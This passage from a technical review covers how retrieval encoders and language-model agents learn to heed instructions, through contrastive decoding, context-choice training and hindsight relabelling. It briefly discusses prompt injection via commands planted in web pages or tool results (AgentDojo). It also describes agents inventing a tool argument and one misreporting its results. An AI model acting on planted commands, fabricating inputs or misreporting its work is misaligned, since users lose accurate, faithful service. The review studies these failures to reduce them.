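| 480,000 original | 5.21 | 21.33 | 4.06 | 2.06 |
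| 240,000 original, 240,000 complementary | 7.57 | 19.73 | 9.02 | 5.61 |
| 440,000 original, 440,000 ordinary | 5.27 | 20.85 | −23.22 | −49.65 |
| 440,000 original, 440,000 complementary | 8.30 | 21.38 | 31.91 | 12.13 |

Replacing half of the original training examples with complementary ones raised p-MRR on FollowIR by 45%, or 2.4 points. It also lowered the ordinary ranking score, perhaps because the model saw a smaller variety of queries and passages. Training on the larger dataset avoided this loss. With a second encoder, bge-m3-retromae, p-MRR rose from 9.40 to 11.47 after training on the smaller mixed dataset and to 13.92 after training on the larger one. Its ordinary ranking score fell from 22.26 to 19.76 and 20.99 respectively, so the larger dataset only partly avoided the loss for this encoder.

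*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) independently supports training on the same text as a right result under one instruction and a wrong result under another. When told to retrieve the paragraph that answered a question, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first 72.4% of the time. This fell to 1.4% when a paraphrase of each question was added to the collection, because the model usually retrieved the paraphrase instead. Myntti and colleagues then trained the model with paraphrases as wrong results when the task was to find answers and as right results when it was to find similar text. This raised the rate to 47.0% with paraphrases in the collection and hardly changed it without them, at 70.6%. Training on the same data without the paraphrases as negatives brought no such improvement.

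A model can still learn some distinctions and miss others. Wu and Zhang tested Promptriever on instructions that swapped what to include and what to exclude, and it got every case right. They also tested reversed relations, where one instruction asked for documents stating that A causes B and the other for documents stating that B causes A. To pass, a model had to choose correctly in both directions and under two wordings of each. Promptriever passed none of the 600 cases, although random guessing would pass about 6%. Zhao and colleagues' scoring model for navigation instructions had shown the same pattern, improving mainly on the kinds of error in its training data. Complementary instructions about regions, periods or formats may therefore not teach a model to handle reversed relations, but Wu and Zhang didn't test the dual-view encoders.

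### Mixing in ordinary retrieval data

Adding ordinary examples made the 305-million-parameter encoder move documents the wrong way on InfoSearch. Zeng and colleagues conclude that when ordinary and instruction examples are mixed evenly, the training signal from the ordinary ones overwhelms the signal from instructions. This is plausible because an ordinary example rewards the model for matching a passage to the query alone. Training on such examples can increase b, the general preference for one passage, without increasing r, the effect of the instruction.

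But the evidence is less clear than the InfoSearch scores suggest. On FollowIR, p-MRR hardly changed when the researchers added ordinary data, going from 5.21 to 5.27 with the first encoder and from 9.40 to 8.84 with the second. The second encoder's InfoSearch score for keywords is uncertain, because the paper's table gives 62.04 but its text gives −62.04. If the table is right, ordinary data produced the best keyword score of the four datasets. And the large drops are in p-MRR, which InfoSearch's creators consider unreliable. There is still some evidence of harm on another measure, because the first encoder's ranking score on a retrieval test based on IFEval fell from 32.1 to 24.3.

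Training on an even mix of ordinary and instruction data can work. The final version of Promptriever trained on roughly equal amounts of each, and it had the highest p-MRR of the encoders that Weller and colleagues compared. In Myntti and colleagues' experiment, half of the training examples had only random negatives, which a model could usually reject by topic without using the instruction, but the other half was still enough to make the model much more sensitive to instructions. The damage that Zeng and colleagues found may therefore depend on the size of the model or the details of training.

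### Whether sensitivity grows with size

Zeng and colleagues also describe instruction sensitivity as "not a capability that accumulates with scale", but a fragile property that needs consistent training. Their experiments don't test the claim about scale, because the two encoders they trained don't isolate the effect of size. The largest general-purpose model they name for comparison has 0.6 billion parameters. *IFIR* (2025), another retrieval benchmark, found that, below one billion parameters, larger models did not reliably follow instructions better. Experiments in that range could easily miss an effect that appears in larger models.

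Larger retrievers don't necessarily follow instructions better. Wu and Zhang report FollowIR scores of 2.6, 10.3 and 7.9 for versions of Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two other models with about 7 billion parameters, E5-Mistral and GritLM, scored 0.0 and 0.7. Myntti and colleagues asked models to retrieve translations of English sentences from a collection that also contained English paraphrases. With the language and instruction that gave each model its best result, harrier-oss-v1 with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the translation first 95.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for Octen-Embedding with 8 billion.

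Model size made a large difference once the training data required the model to use its instruction. Wu and Zhang trained two Qwen3-Embedding models on reversed instructions for five kinds of relation, such as cause and effect, and tested them on a sixth. Before training, neither model passed any of these tests. Afterwards, the 0.6-billion-parameter model passed 35.7% and the 4-billion-parameter model passed 92.5%. On more naturally worded examples, they passed 13.5% and 70.1%. The smaller model could learn to reverse its ranking for the kinds of relation it was trained on, but the larger one was much better at applying this to a new kind.

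Weller and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with no retrieval training, scored 10.1 on the FollowIR tests as a reranker, while E5-Mistral, a retriever built on a Mistral model, scored −3.5. The comparison isn't exact, because rerankers have the advantage of processing the instruction and document together. But it fits the view that a large model can lose its sensitivity to instructions when further training doesn't require it. The same loss may also occur outside retrieval, such as when developers turn vision-language models into robot policies.

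The claim about scale does not seem to hold for language models that generate text. In Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, the largest Qwen3.5 model was far better than the smallest at choosing a wrong answer when told to. All of those models had been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that size alone would be enough.

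## Decoding that contrasts predictions with and without the instruction

Without further training, developers can also make a language model's output depend more on its instruction by changing decoding, the step that turns the model's predictions into text. Like the guidance that Fang and colleagues applied to robot policies, these methods run the model twice, with and without part of its input, and amplify the difference between the predictions.

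### The formula

At each step, a language model gives every token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to eᶻ. Let z_with be the scores given the full input, and z_without the scores when part of the input is missing or altered. The next token is then chosen using

z = z_with + α(z_with − z_without)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding. The same formula can be written as

z = z_without + (1 + α)(z_with − z_without)

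which is the classifier-free guidance already used with robot policies, with a guidance strength ω of 1 + α. In terms of probabilities, it is

p(a) ∝ p_with(a) · [p_with(a) / p_without(a)]^α

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses this formula to define the whole family.

Suppose a language model has to choose between the words "door" and "window", with the same probabilities as in the earlier example: 0.95 and 0.05 without the command, and 0.60 and 0.40 with it. At α = 1, the two words get these weights:

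"door": 0.60² / 0.95 ≈ 0.38

"window": 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20

Dividing by the total gives "window" a probability of about 0.89. Any α above 0.16 would be enough to put it ahead.

This happens in real models. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a false statement that the official language of France is English, along with a prompt to rely on the context, and then asked a question that depended on the statement. The score for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and the score for "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still answered "French". With these scores, an α of 0.08 would have been enough to reverse the order.

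As with OpenVLA-OFT, contrast helps little when the difference it amplifies is small or unhelpful. It can also promote words that are improbable both with and without the instruction. Suppose a stray third word has a probability of 0.001% without the instruction and 1% with it. Its weight at α = 1 is 0.01² / 0.00001 = 10, so it would be chosen about 74% of the time. To prevent this, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) exclude any token less than a tenth as probable as the top token under the full prompt. The cutoff here is about 6%, which removes the stray word and keeps "window".

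### What the second run leaves out

If the second run lacks only the instruction, the amplified difference is the log-ratio from the discussion of the information bound. Many methods remove something else, so they amplify a different quantity.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the technique from image generation to text. Their second run leaves out the whole prompt. At α = 0.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, higher than a 540-billion-parameter model's 77.9%. But its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. On maths problems that required written reasoning, mild guidance raised accuracy and strong guidance lowered it. Leaving out the whole prompt amplifies the effect of the document and the instruction together, so these results don't show which of them had too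 little influence on the model's output.

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without a document, keeping the question in both. One of its tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in each passage with a different name or place, and the model should give the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding at α = 1.

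Context-aware decoding can also contrast predictions with and without an instruction. In MemoTrap, a model is asked to give a well-known saying an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". Leaving the request for the new ending out of the second run raised LLaMA-30B's success from 25.8% to 50.6%. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters, improved less, from 82.0% to 88.7%. On questions with unaltered passages, the method lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%.

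Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, kept the input text and replaced the instruction with a distorted one. Their most successful version told the model to "always respond with the opposite of what you're asked". They subtract a fraction ε of the resulting scores, z̃:

z − εz̃ = (1 − ε)[z + (ε / (1 − ε))(z − z̃)]

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which token scores highest. So if the model always picks the top token, as it did in most of their experiments, the method is the same as the general formula with α = ε / (1 − ε). Their usual ε of 0.3 gives an α of about 0.43.

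They used the 119 test tasks from the collection that Kung and Peng had studied. For four models tuned on that collection, overlap with reference answers rose by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. For Alpaca, which was tuned on other data, it rose from 23.6 to 31.4. Leaving the instruction out worked almost as well as reversing it, with a score of 31.2 for Alpaca.

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) compared these choices on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts contain a passage, a question and a directive to answer from the passage. They measured how much less probable the model's own answers became when they changed one part of the prompt. At the median, swapping in an unrelated passage had 22 times the effect of reversing the directive. Context-aware decoding removes the passage and rewords the directive that mentions it, so it mostly amplifies the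 passage's influence.

Their own method, factorized contrastive decoding, uses two extra runs, one with the opposite directive and one with an unrelated passage. It adds both differences, weighting the directive's by 1 and the passage's by 0.5. The table gives average scores on ordinary passages and on passages that contradict what the models had memorised, where the passage's answer counts as correct.

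| Decoding | Change in the extra runs | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware | Passage removed, directive reworded | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Random passage | Unrelated passage | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Instructive | Opposite directive | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Factorized | Unrelated passage and opposite directive, separately | 67.4 | 75.5 |

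Contrasting predictions that differ only in the directive improved results by 5.8 points on passages that contradict the model's memory and did not worsen them on average on ordinary passages. When the passage and the model's memory agree, "use the passage" and "use your own knowledge" lead to the same answer, so there is little difference to amplify. An unrelated passage changes the prediction under both directives.

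### Turning up the system prompt

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to system prompts. One run uses the developer's system prompt and the other uses a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The paper calls α the system prompt strength.

They tested five models on IFEval, moving the constraints into the system prompt and leaving the basic request in the user's message. They also tested whether a model restricted to one subject, such as medicine, would refuse questions about other subjects and still answer legitimate ones.

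| Model | IFEval, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Off-topic questions refused, α = 0 and 1 | Legitimate questions accepted, α = 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% | 65.5%, 76.2% | 53.3%, 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 33.1%, 46.5% | 88.8%, 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% | 51.9%, 61.3% | 90.4%, 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% | 17.9%, 60.6% | 98.9%, 72.5% |
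| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% | 50.3%, 75.5% | 80.3%, 66.0% |

Strict IFEval accuracy rose for every model at α = 1 but fell at α = 2, where four of the five did worse than with no contrast. The gains in these figures average 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 in the paper's text, and more than half of that 3.1 comes from Llama. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell for all five models, by an average of 15 points at α = 1, although it is described in the text as one that "remains stable or even increases". At α = 2, Llama accepted only 43.9% of these questions.

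The restrictive system prompt probably makes refusals a little more likely for every question, and contrast amplifies this along with the useful distinction between on-topic and off-topic questions. Using a more specific system prompt in the second run avoids much of this problem. When that prompt described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Llama refused 62.8% of off-topic questions at α = 3 and accepted 96.2% of legitimate ones. But it refused only 4.8% of off-topic questions written to trick it, versus 15.4% under the default contrast at α = 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the more specific prompt raised acceptance of legitimate questions but lowered refusals of off-topic ones from 65.5% to 53.4%.

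Stronger contrast helped most when the instruction went against the model's training as an assistant. When told to act as a student who is bad at maths, Qwen2.5-14B still got 91% of problems right at α = 0, but only 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. However, its accuracy when told to act as a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with an α between 0.5 and 1.

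Contrast also made results depend less on how the system prompt was worded. Across five versions of the IFEval system prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 56.8% and 63.8% without contrast and between 65.0% and 68.6% with it, an average gain of about 6 points. The main results use the wording with the smallest gain, so they may understate the benefit for less carefully written prompts.

### Guidance compared with training

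Mu and colleagues tested both contrastive decoding and further training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the decoding, they usually contrasted the model's predictions with and without the system prompt. The training used about 150,000 examples of good responses and 30,000 preference pairs. In two thirds of the pairs, the rejected response had been written for a different system prompt or for looser constraints, which is similar to swapping instructions in other preference training.

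| Test of the system prompt | Original model | Original, α = 0.5 | Trained model | Trained, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| IFEval constraints | 66.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Protecting an access code | 55.4% | 59.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Realistic requests, many in conflict with the prompt | 51.9% | 54.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
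| Rules that users try to get around | 62.3% | 63.5% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

Contrast improved scores about four fifths as much as training did on the distraction test and half as much on IFEval, but very little where users tried to get around the rules. These results fit Mu and colleagues' suggestion that guidance amplifies mechanisms the model already has for enforcing its system prompt. A model that has lost track of an instruction among other text may still respond to it weakly, but one that hasn't learned which of two conflicting instructions takes priority may have no useful difference to amplify. After training, contrast made little further difference on any of the tests.

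### When the context is wrong

The main objection to contrast is that it assumes the amplified input deserves more weight. Suppose a model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Let L be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. The formula gives

L = L_with + α(L_with − L_without)

If a misleading passage changes the model's answer from right to wrong, L_without is positive and L_with is negative. Every positive α then makes the error worse. An α between −1 and 0 would mix the two predictions and might recover the right answer.

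Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, built a test around this problem. They first checked which facts each of four models knew without a passage, then supplied true or false passages. Their remedy, conflict-aware decoding, sets α separately for each token. It is positive if the model's top token is more probable with the passage than without it, and negative otherwise. Its size depends on how much the two predictions differ. Averaged over the four models, the share of exactly correct answers was as follows:

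| Decoding | Model wrong, passage true | Model right, passage false | Model right, passage true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 3.1% | 81.8% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 46.0% | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| Conflict-aware | 83.3% | 22.1% | 85.2% |

Context-aware decoding lowered accuracy mostly when the passage was true, because ordinary decoding already failed on almost all the false passages. Contrast also changes the score of the token that ends an answer. As a result, Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Llama3-8B kept copying the passage after giving the right answer. Both count as wrong under exact scoring.

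These models had no instruction tuning, which may have made the damage worse. Using instruction-tuned models and more lenient scoring, Lee and colleagues found an average loss of only 2.1 points on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding still gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for their own method. Conflict-aware decoding also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4% on one standard set of questions with reliable passages.

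Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, try to avoid changing answers that are already good. If the predictions with and without the passage are similar, and one candidate is clearly the most likely without it, their method uses the prediction without the passage. Otherwise it normally uses the ordinary prediction with the passage, and contrasts the two predictions only if no candidate is clearly the most likely with the passage.

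On questions chosen to separate helpful passages from unhelpful ones, no-worse decoding beat context-aware decoding by 26 to 42 points. It used contrast for only 1–2% of tokens, and removing contrast made almost no difference in a smaller test, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the two ordinary predictions. The protection against misleading passages is limited. In the smaller test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% of one set of questions correctly without a passage. With a misleading passage, it answered 29% correctly, and no-worse decoding raised this only to 31%.

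Lee and colleagues later found that their method beat no-worse decoding by 3.8 points, which leaves no-worse decoding barely ahead of ordinary sampling. But their tests reward a model for repeating a false claim from a passage, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, whereas those of Jiang and colleagues penalise it. The better answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the passage says or what is true, so the instruction has to specify which.

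Neither remedy was designed for instructions, and both could make a model follow them less. In the "door" and "window" example, no-worse decoding would use the prediction made without the command, because the two predictions are fairly similar and one word is clearly the most likely without the command. Conflict-aware decoding would set α to about −0.14, lowering the probability of "window" from 0.40 to 0.32. Both rules treat a model's confidence without the extra input as a sign of knowledge. That is reasonable for facts, but when the extra input is an instruction, the confidence may only reflect a habit that the instruction is meant to override.

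### Agents that work in many steps

None of these studies tested contrastive decoding on a language-model agent that carries out a task over many steps. Mu and colleagues came closest. Some of their distraction tests include up to 20 earlier exchanges, but the model writes only one new response. They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and may come across planted commands, but they report results only for the original and trained models, not for contrastive decoding. Supervised training reduced the share of planted commands that succeeded from 4.2% to 0.9%, and adding preference training reduced it to zero. Jiang and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work.

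Guidance has helped some robot policies, which act over many steps. However, *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a robot policy with an optional form of guidance, warns that strong guidance can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

Contrastive decoding may run into difficulties with language-model agents. The runs with and without the instruction would normally both include the agent's earlier actions, so the difference between their predictions could shrink during the task, as it does when a robot arm is already halfway to the drawer. Errors could also accumulate. If contrast made 7.1% of right decisions wrong, independently at each step, a sequence of ten right decisions would remain entirely right only 48% of the time.

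What the second run leaves out matters more for agents. If it leaves out the whole prompt, including any web page the agent has read, the contrast amplifies commands planted in that page along with the user's request. Leaving out only the system prompt or the user's request avoids this. The second run still roughly doubles the computation, and the developer needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

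## Contrasting trajectories and relabelled requests for language-model agents

A language-model agent's context grows as it reads files and runs commands. By the time it edits a program, the detail that should determine the edit may be one line among thousands. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextRL, a training method for models that overlook such details. It adds an exercise to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the model receives a request, an answer and two similar contexts, and must choose the context that supports the answer.

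ContextRL swaps the context, o, and leaves the request, ℓ, fixed. It can therefore teach a model to use its context, but it doesn't reward the model for responding to a changed request.

### Choosing the context behind an answer

Xu and colleagues first used the exercise as a test, with 200 pairs of coding trajectories and 200 pairs of images. A trajectory is the record of an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose reliably, while open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters were close to chance, about 40 points behind. In the training version of the coding exercise, the prompt contains two whole trajectories and can be up to 32,768 tokens long, and the model answers with a single letter. If the test used the same format, a model could score low partly because two long records are hard to compare.

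For training, the researchers searched 66,000 coding trajectories for pairs that were hard to tell apart. The request behind each trajectory is a bug report, and the answer is the patch that fixes the bug. Both trajectories in a pair had to come from the same version of the same repository, and both patches had to change the same file and the same function or class. The bug reports had to be different but related. The researchers then masked the edits in the trajectories so that a model couldn't just match the text of the patch. GPT-5.4 rejected pairs with giveaways, such as a large difference in length, and people checked the unclear cases, which left only 1,000 pairs.

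The published prompt for this exercise includes the patch and the two trajectories but not the bug report, so the model has to infer from each trajectory which bug the agent was trying to fix.

Let Δ be the model's score for the letter of the right context minus its score for the letter of the wrong one. The loss for the exercise is

L_choice = −log σ(clip(Δ, −5, 5))

and the full objective is

L = L_GRPO + λ L_choice

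L_GRPO is the loss for group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each task and makes the better ones more likely. An attempt at a coding task earns a reward only if its patch passes all the tests. The weight λ is 0.005 or 0.001, depending on the model. The clip stops training on a pair once the model favours the right context by odds of about 148 to 1. It also stops training when the model favours the wrong context that strongly, so the loss can't correct the most confident mistakes.

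If either context is equally likely to be the right one, the best possible value of Δ is

log p(a | o⁺) − log p(a | o⁻)

where o⁺ is the right context and o⁻ the wrong one. This is how much more probable the answer is in one context than in the other. The image loss in MDPO trains a similar difference, but it acts on the model's probability of writing the answer. ContextRL acts only on the probability of a letter, so the agent's coding improves only if the skill carries over.

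### Small gains on coding and long documents

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, and Klear-AgentForge-8B, which its developers had already trained for coding. ContextRL used 7,000 coding tasks and the 1,000 pairs, while the ordinary version used 8,000 coding tasks.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, ContextRL | Klear, ordinary | Klear, ContextRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 30.2% |
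| SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 4.0% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 46.3% | 47.4% | 22.3% | 24.0% |
| LongBench v2 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 27.0% | 29.6% |
| LongBench v2, longest inputs only | 26.9% | 29.6% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| Finding a planted fact in a long text | 98.5% | 99.0% | 65.5% | 71.3% |

SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real bugs. Its Verified set has 500 tasks, so the rise from 6.2% to 7.0% is four more bugs fixed. LongBench v2 has 108 questions in its longest group, so the gains there are three more correct answers for Qwen3-8B and five more for Klear. ContextRL scored higher in every row, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but each column comes from a single trained model, so the rows aren't independent. The gains over the five benchmarks average 1.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.9 for Klear, somewhat less than the published 1.5 and 3.2.

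The result also depends on λ. With Klear, values of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as ordinary training. Only 0.005 helped. The researchers compared these values on the same benchmark they used for the main results, so the reported gain is probably a little too high.

A version with 7,000 pairs of images had similar effects. Average scores on 12 visual benchmarks rose by 2.0 points for one model and 1.6 for another.

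### The same pairs without the special loss

Xu and colleagues used the pairs in two other ways to test whether the pairs alone would have been enough. In one, they trained the model to imitate the right choices before ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, they mixed the pairs in with the coding tasks and rewarded the model for each right choice.

| Use of the pairs | Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | Klear, SWE-bench Verified |
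|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Reward for each right choice | 5.6% | 27.6% |
| ContextRL | 7.0% | 30.2% |

Imitation taught the models to choose the right context at least as well as ContextRL did in nearly every case, but it badly damaged their performance as agents. The researchers think that training on one-letter answers pulled the models away from the long exchanges that coding requires. Models trained with rewards hardly learned to choose the right context.

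Damage to the agent's habits can't be the whole explanation, because imitation did no such damage in the image experiments and average scores still stayed within 0.2 points of those from ordinary training. A model can evidently learn to pick the right context without using that skill in its other answers. ContextRL trains context selection and answering at the same time, which may help to connect the two skills.

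Both controls still required the model to choose between contexts, although the paper's abstract describes them as turning the pairs into standard examples with a request, a context and an answer. Neither trained the agent to write the right patch in each context. The experiment therefore compares ways of teaching the model to choose between contexts, and does not show whether ordinary training on the same material would have worked.

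In CAST, by contrast, ordinary imitation of counterfactual examples roughly doubled a robot's success rate, according to the paper's headline figures. The difference is most likely due to the form of the examples. Each CAST example was a sample of the task the robot actually had to perform, so the ordinary loss was enough to penalise a policy that ignored its instruction.

Other differences may have contributed. Glossop and colleagues generated 86,000 short counterfactual movements, compared with ContextRL's 1,000 pairs. Their standard model largely ignored language, so it had a lot of room to improve. They also started from a vision-language model that had no robot skills to lose, whereas Klear was already a trained agent.

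### Paired situations for tool-using agents

A later experiment supports the explanation based on the form of the examples. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) trained tool-calling agents on about 30,000 situations, which they made by editing recorded conversations. One kind of edit removes a necessary value, such as a phone number, from the user's message, so the agent should ask for it before calling the tool. Other edits remove a tool or an earlier result. Just over half of the situations are paired with another that requires a different action.

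These data helped even with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the right action. Qwen3-8B scored 51.9% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, compared with 47.2% after the same kind of training on one of the original datasets. The edited data also drew on a second dataset and had gone through extra filtering, so the edits may not explain the whole gain. Here the agent trained on the task it was meant to perform, as the robots in CAST did, and needed no special loss.

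StateAlign then adds a contrastive term. Let x be the whole situation, including the request, and x′ its partner. For each token aₜ that the agent writes, a frozen copy of the original model gives the value

rₜ = clip(log π₀(aₜ | x, a₍<t₎) − log π₀(aₜ | x′, a₍<t₎), −1, 1)

When it computes these probabilities, the frozen model also sees an example of the right course of action for each situation. Training makes tokens with a positive value more probable and those with a negative value less probable. Each token's value closely resembles the log-ratio from the information bound, but uses a different situation instead of a missing instruction. Unlike ContextRL's loss, this training signal applies directly to the agent's own reasoning and actions.

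The contrastive term raised scores on the tool-use benchmark by 0.5 to 2.2 points across three sizes of Qwen3, though scores typically varied by about a point between evaluations. It reduced hallucinated tool use more clearly. When no tool was available, Qwen3-14B hallucinated one in 53.9% of cases before training, 56.9% after training on rewards alone and 45.0% after training with the contrastive term.

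Another test measured whether agents ask for missing values. In 95% of cases, the original Qwen3-8B noted in its reasoning that a value was missing, but it asked for the value in only 69% of those cases. In one example, it concluded that it should ask for the user's phone number, but then called the tool with an invented one. After StateAlign training, the rate of asking rose to 83%, and the agent still chose the right tool 97% of the time when the value was present. LoopTool, a competing agent trained on mostly ordinary tool calls, reached 81%, so paired situations aren't the only way to teach this.

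### Requests that fit failed runs

Hindsight relabelling pairs what an agent did with a new request that its behaviour would have satisfied. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers replace the goal a robot missed with the one it reached. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applied the idea to language models and added a contrastive loss that makes matching pairs of instructions and outputs more probable and other pairs less probable.

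Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, used relabelling for agents that operate websites and software tools. GPT-3.5 attempted 612 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, which produced 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones. A language model discarded runs with serious errors and listed what each remaining run had achieved. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new request to match those achievements, and Qwen2.5-72B checked it. About 71% of the failed runs ended up with a new request.

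Human judges accepted 97% of a sample of these requests, but one of the paper's examples is doubtful. The original request was for a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, of which 8 were recent, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The new request is for all open issues with their labels and dates. The agent retrieved that list, but its final report omits it and gives the wrong number of open issues.

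Ding tested the trained models on 200 other WebArena tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were as follows:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Failed runs with random requests | 20.4% |
| Failed runs with relabelled requests | 24.0% |
| The same, with preference training | 26.5% |

The full method improved four models by 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on a second benchmark, ToolBench, compared with training on successful runs alone.

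Training with random requests scored 2.6 points higher than training on successful runs alone. Because a random request is unrelated to what the agent did, this gain can't come from learning to follow requests. It probably comes from extra practice at operating websites. Matching the requests to the runs added another 3.6 points. Oddly, the original requests did worse than random ones, perhaps because the data with original requests included the runs with serious errors.

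### When relabelling makes the request matter

The information bound helps to separate these effects. Besides the limit H(ℓ | o), there is a matching one for the output:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(a | o)

Relabelling changes the requests but not the actions. The variety in what the agent did from the same starting point therefore limits how much information the new requests can add, however varied they are.

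Suppose a robot in the room with the door and the window receives 50 commands to go to each. It obeys every door command, but it also goes to the door after 40 of the window commands. If we keep only the successes, there are 50 door examples and 10 window examples, and ignoring the command raises the training loss by 0.65 bits per example. If we also relabel the 40 failures as "go to the door", there are 90 door examples and 10 window examples, and ignoring the command raises the loss by only 0.47 bits. The increase is smaller because the failures came from the robot's habit of going to the door, so relabelling them adds only door examples.

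Failures that differ from the habit have the opposite effect. Suppose the robot succeeds on 50 door commands and fails on 50 commands to find a lamp, going to the window in 25 of those runs and to a cupboard in the other 25. The successes alone give 0 bits, since every run goes to the door. Adding the failures, relabelled as window and cupboard commands, raises the figure to 1.5 bits. CAST generates new movements, so it doesn't depend on the failures happening to vary.

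In WebArena, the training data probably required the agent to use the request even before any relabelling. The 612 training tasks cover five kinds of site. If they were spread evenly and all the tasks on a site began at its home page, the uncertainty about the request would be about 7 bits at the first step. An agent can't guess from a home page what the user wants, so relabelling mostly adds examples to data that already require the request. Ding reports that the relabelled requests were more varied than the original successful ones, covering 14 of 18 types of task instead of 11. But the bound depends on how varied the requests are from the same starting point, and these counts cover the whole dataset.

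But relabelling can lose the finer details of a request. In the example with the project issues, the agent mishandled the 30-day condition, and the new request left it out. Imitating such examples gives an agent no practice with the conditions it tends to miss.

Two other projects used failed runs differently. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues relabelled a robot's failures during training. On tasks with new instructions, the robot matched the final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the attempts. This shows that the failures contained useful behaviour, but the comparison is of learning speed, not sensitivity to the instruction. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) gave the agent each rewritten task and ran it again, which turned roughly half of the failures into successes.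 Running the agent again can add new actions and also tests whether it does the task when asked. They used the results to write a library of instructions for the agent to consult, without retraining the model.

### Training that swaps the request

AgentHER's preference training does swap the request itself. It keeps the failed run a fixed and compares its score under the new request ℓ′ with its score under the original ℓ:

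L = −w log σ(s(ℓ′, a) − s(ℓ, a))

where s is the score from direct preference optimization and w gives less weight to runs with worse errors. As with MDPO's image loss, a model that ignores the swapped input gains nothing. The labels are also sound in principle, because the run really did fail the original request. This is the step where the 30-day condition counts, since the same run is right without the condition and wrong with it.

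Adding this step raised success from 24.0% to 26.5%. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the preferred requests, so a model could still take a shortcut by learning to make runs like these more probable after requests in GPT-4o-mini's style and less probable after others. The test tasks used WebArena's own requests, so this shortcut can't explain the gain, but it may have limited the gain. Ding didn't test whether the trained agent changes its behaviour when one condition in a request changes.

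When StateAlign removes a value from the user's message, it changes the request but not the user's goal. It provides the right action for the message both with and without the value.

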